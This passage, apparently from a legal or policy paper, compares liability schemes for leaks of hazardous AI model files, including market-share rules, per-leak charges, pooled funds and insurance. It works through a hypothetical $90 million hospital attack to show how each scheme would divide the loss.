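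A market-share rule goes further and applies even when the source of the harm is unknown. Each party that could have created the danger pays in proportion to its share of the total risk. Perry cites Mark Sundahl's proposal to apply such a rule to orbital debris that nobody can identify. For models, the right share is hard to determine. If states paid according to the number of hazardous models they had licensed, a country with forty well-guarded models would pay ten times as much as one with four badly guarded ones. Drafters could weight the shares by inspection results, but governments would then fight over every inspection.

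A fixed charge per leak avoids the question of causation, because the host state would pay the same amount whether the file did no harm or a great deal. If one leak in twenty led to an attack costing $90 million, the average cost of a leak would be $4.5 million, and a charge of that size would give states about the right incentive to prevent leaks. These figures are invented, and nobody has enough experience of such leaks to supply real ones. The charge would also be far too small to compensate C for a leak that did serious harm, so the charges would have to be pooled in a fund.

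The charge would also make reporting a leak more expensive. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, reporting would be cheaper than silence only if the penalty for a hidden leak exceeded $45 million.

A pooled fund would pay victims first and settle blame later. If there were fifty permitted facilities, each with a 2 per cent chance of a leak in any year, there would be one leak a year on average. On the same assumptions about harm, the fund would need about $4.5 million a year, or $90,000 from each facility. That is affordable, but one attack with a model tuned on biology could cost more than the fund collected in a century, so the fund would need a public guarantee, a ceiling on payments, or both.

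Private insurance could provide the first layer of compensation. Tran reports that insurers at Lloyd's of London and elsewhere have begun to sell cover for some AI risks. An insurer that would lose money from a leak has a reason to inspect the facility and to charge more for poor security. But insurers work best with risks they can estimate and limit, and they have almost no past claims to help them price the theft of a hazardous model. If a facility cannot find insurance at any reasonable price, perhaps a government should not license it.

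A pooled fund on top of compulsory insurance looks like the best of these choices, mainly because patients in C would not have to wait for two governments to settle where a file came from. Its weakness is that careful facilities would subsidise careless ones. Raising a facility's contributions after a bad inspection would reduce this subsidy, and the fund could demand repayment from any state that had broken its obligations.

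### Dividing the loss

Suppose the attack on C's hospitals cost $90 million, C did what it reasonably could to limit the damage, and nobody finds out who uploaded the file. The institute has $20 million of insurance and the university has none. How the cost is divided then depends on the agreement.

Under a rule of presumed causation, A and B would be liable together for the whole loss except any part they could show would have happened anyway. Suppose the tribunal accepts, based on tests, that a public model would have broken into some of the hospitals, causing $30 million of the damage. C would bear that part itself. For the remaining $60 million, the agreement could borrow from the space convention, which divides the burden by fault when two space objects collide and injure a third state, or equally if fault cannot be established. Under an equal split, A and B would owe $30 million each.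 A's licence requires the institute to repay A, so the insurer would cover $20 million of A's half, leaving A with $10 million.

Under a pooled fund, the institute is liable for every copy of its model, including the one it sent abroad. Its insurer pays the first $20 million. The fund pays the other $70 million, regardless of what a public model could have done. The host states finance the fund according to the risk of the models they license. A's share is 30 per cent. B licenses a few facilities, so its share is 10 per cent. C contributes nothing because it licenses no models.

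| Who bears the loss | Presumed causation | Pooled fund |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's insurer | $20 million | $20 million |
| State A | $10 million | $21 million |
| State B | $30 million | $7 million |
| Other host states | Nothing | $42 million |
| State C | $30 million | Nothing |
| Total | $90 million | $90 million |

B would strongly prefer the fund. Under the presumption, B pays more than any other government found liable, even though it did not license the institute, because its university had no insurance. If the parties chose the presumption, B ought to require universities to have insurance before they accept such a file. A does better under the presumption in this example, but only because the institute was insured and B paid half. If the institute had not shared the model, A would have owed $40 million, which is the full $60 million less the $20 million of insurance.

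The other host states have the most reason to object to the fund, since they would pay $42 million for a leak they had no part in. They might accept this because the next leak could come from one of their own facilities. They could also insist that the fund recover its money if the facts came out later. If an investigation showed the following year that the university had left the file on an open server and that B had never inspected it, the fund could claim the $70 million from B and return it to the contributors.
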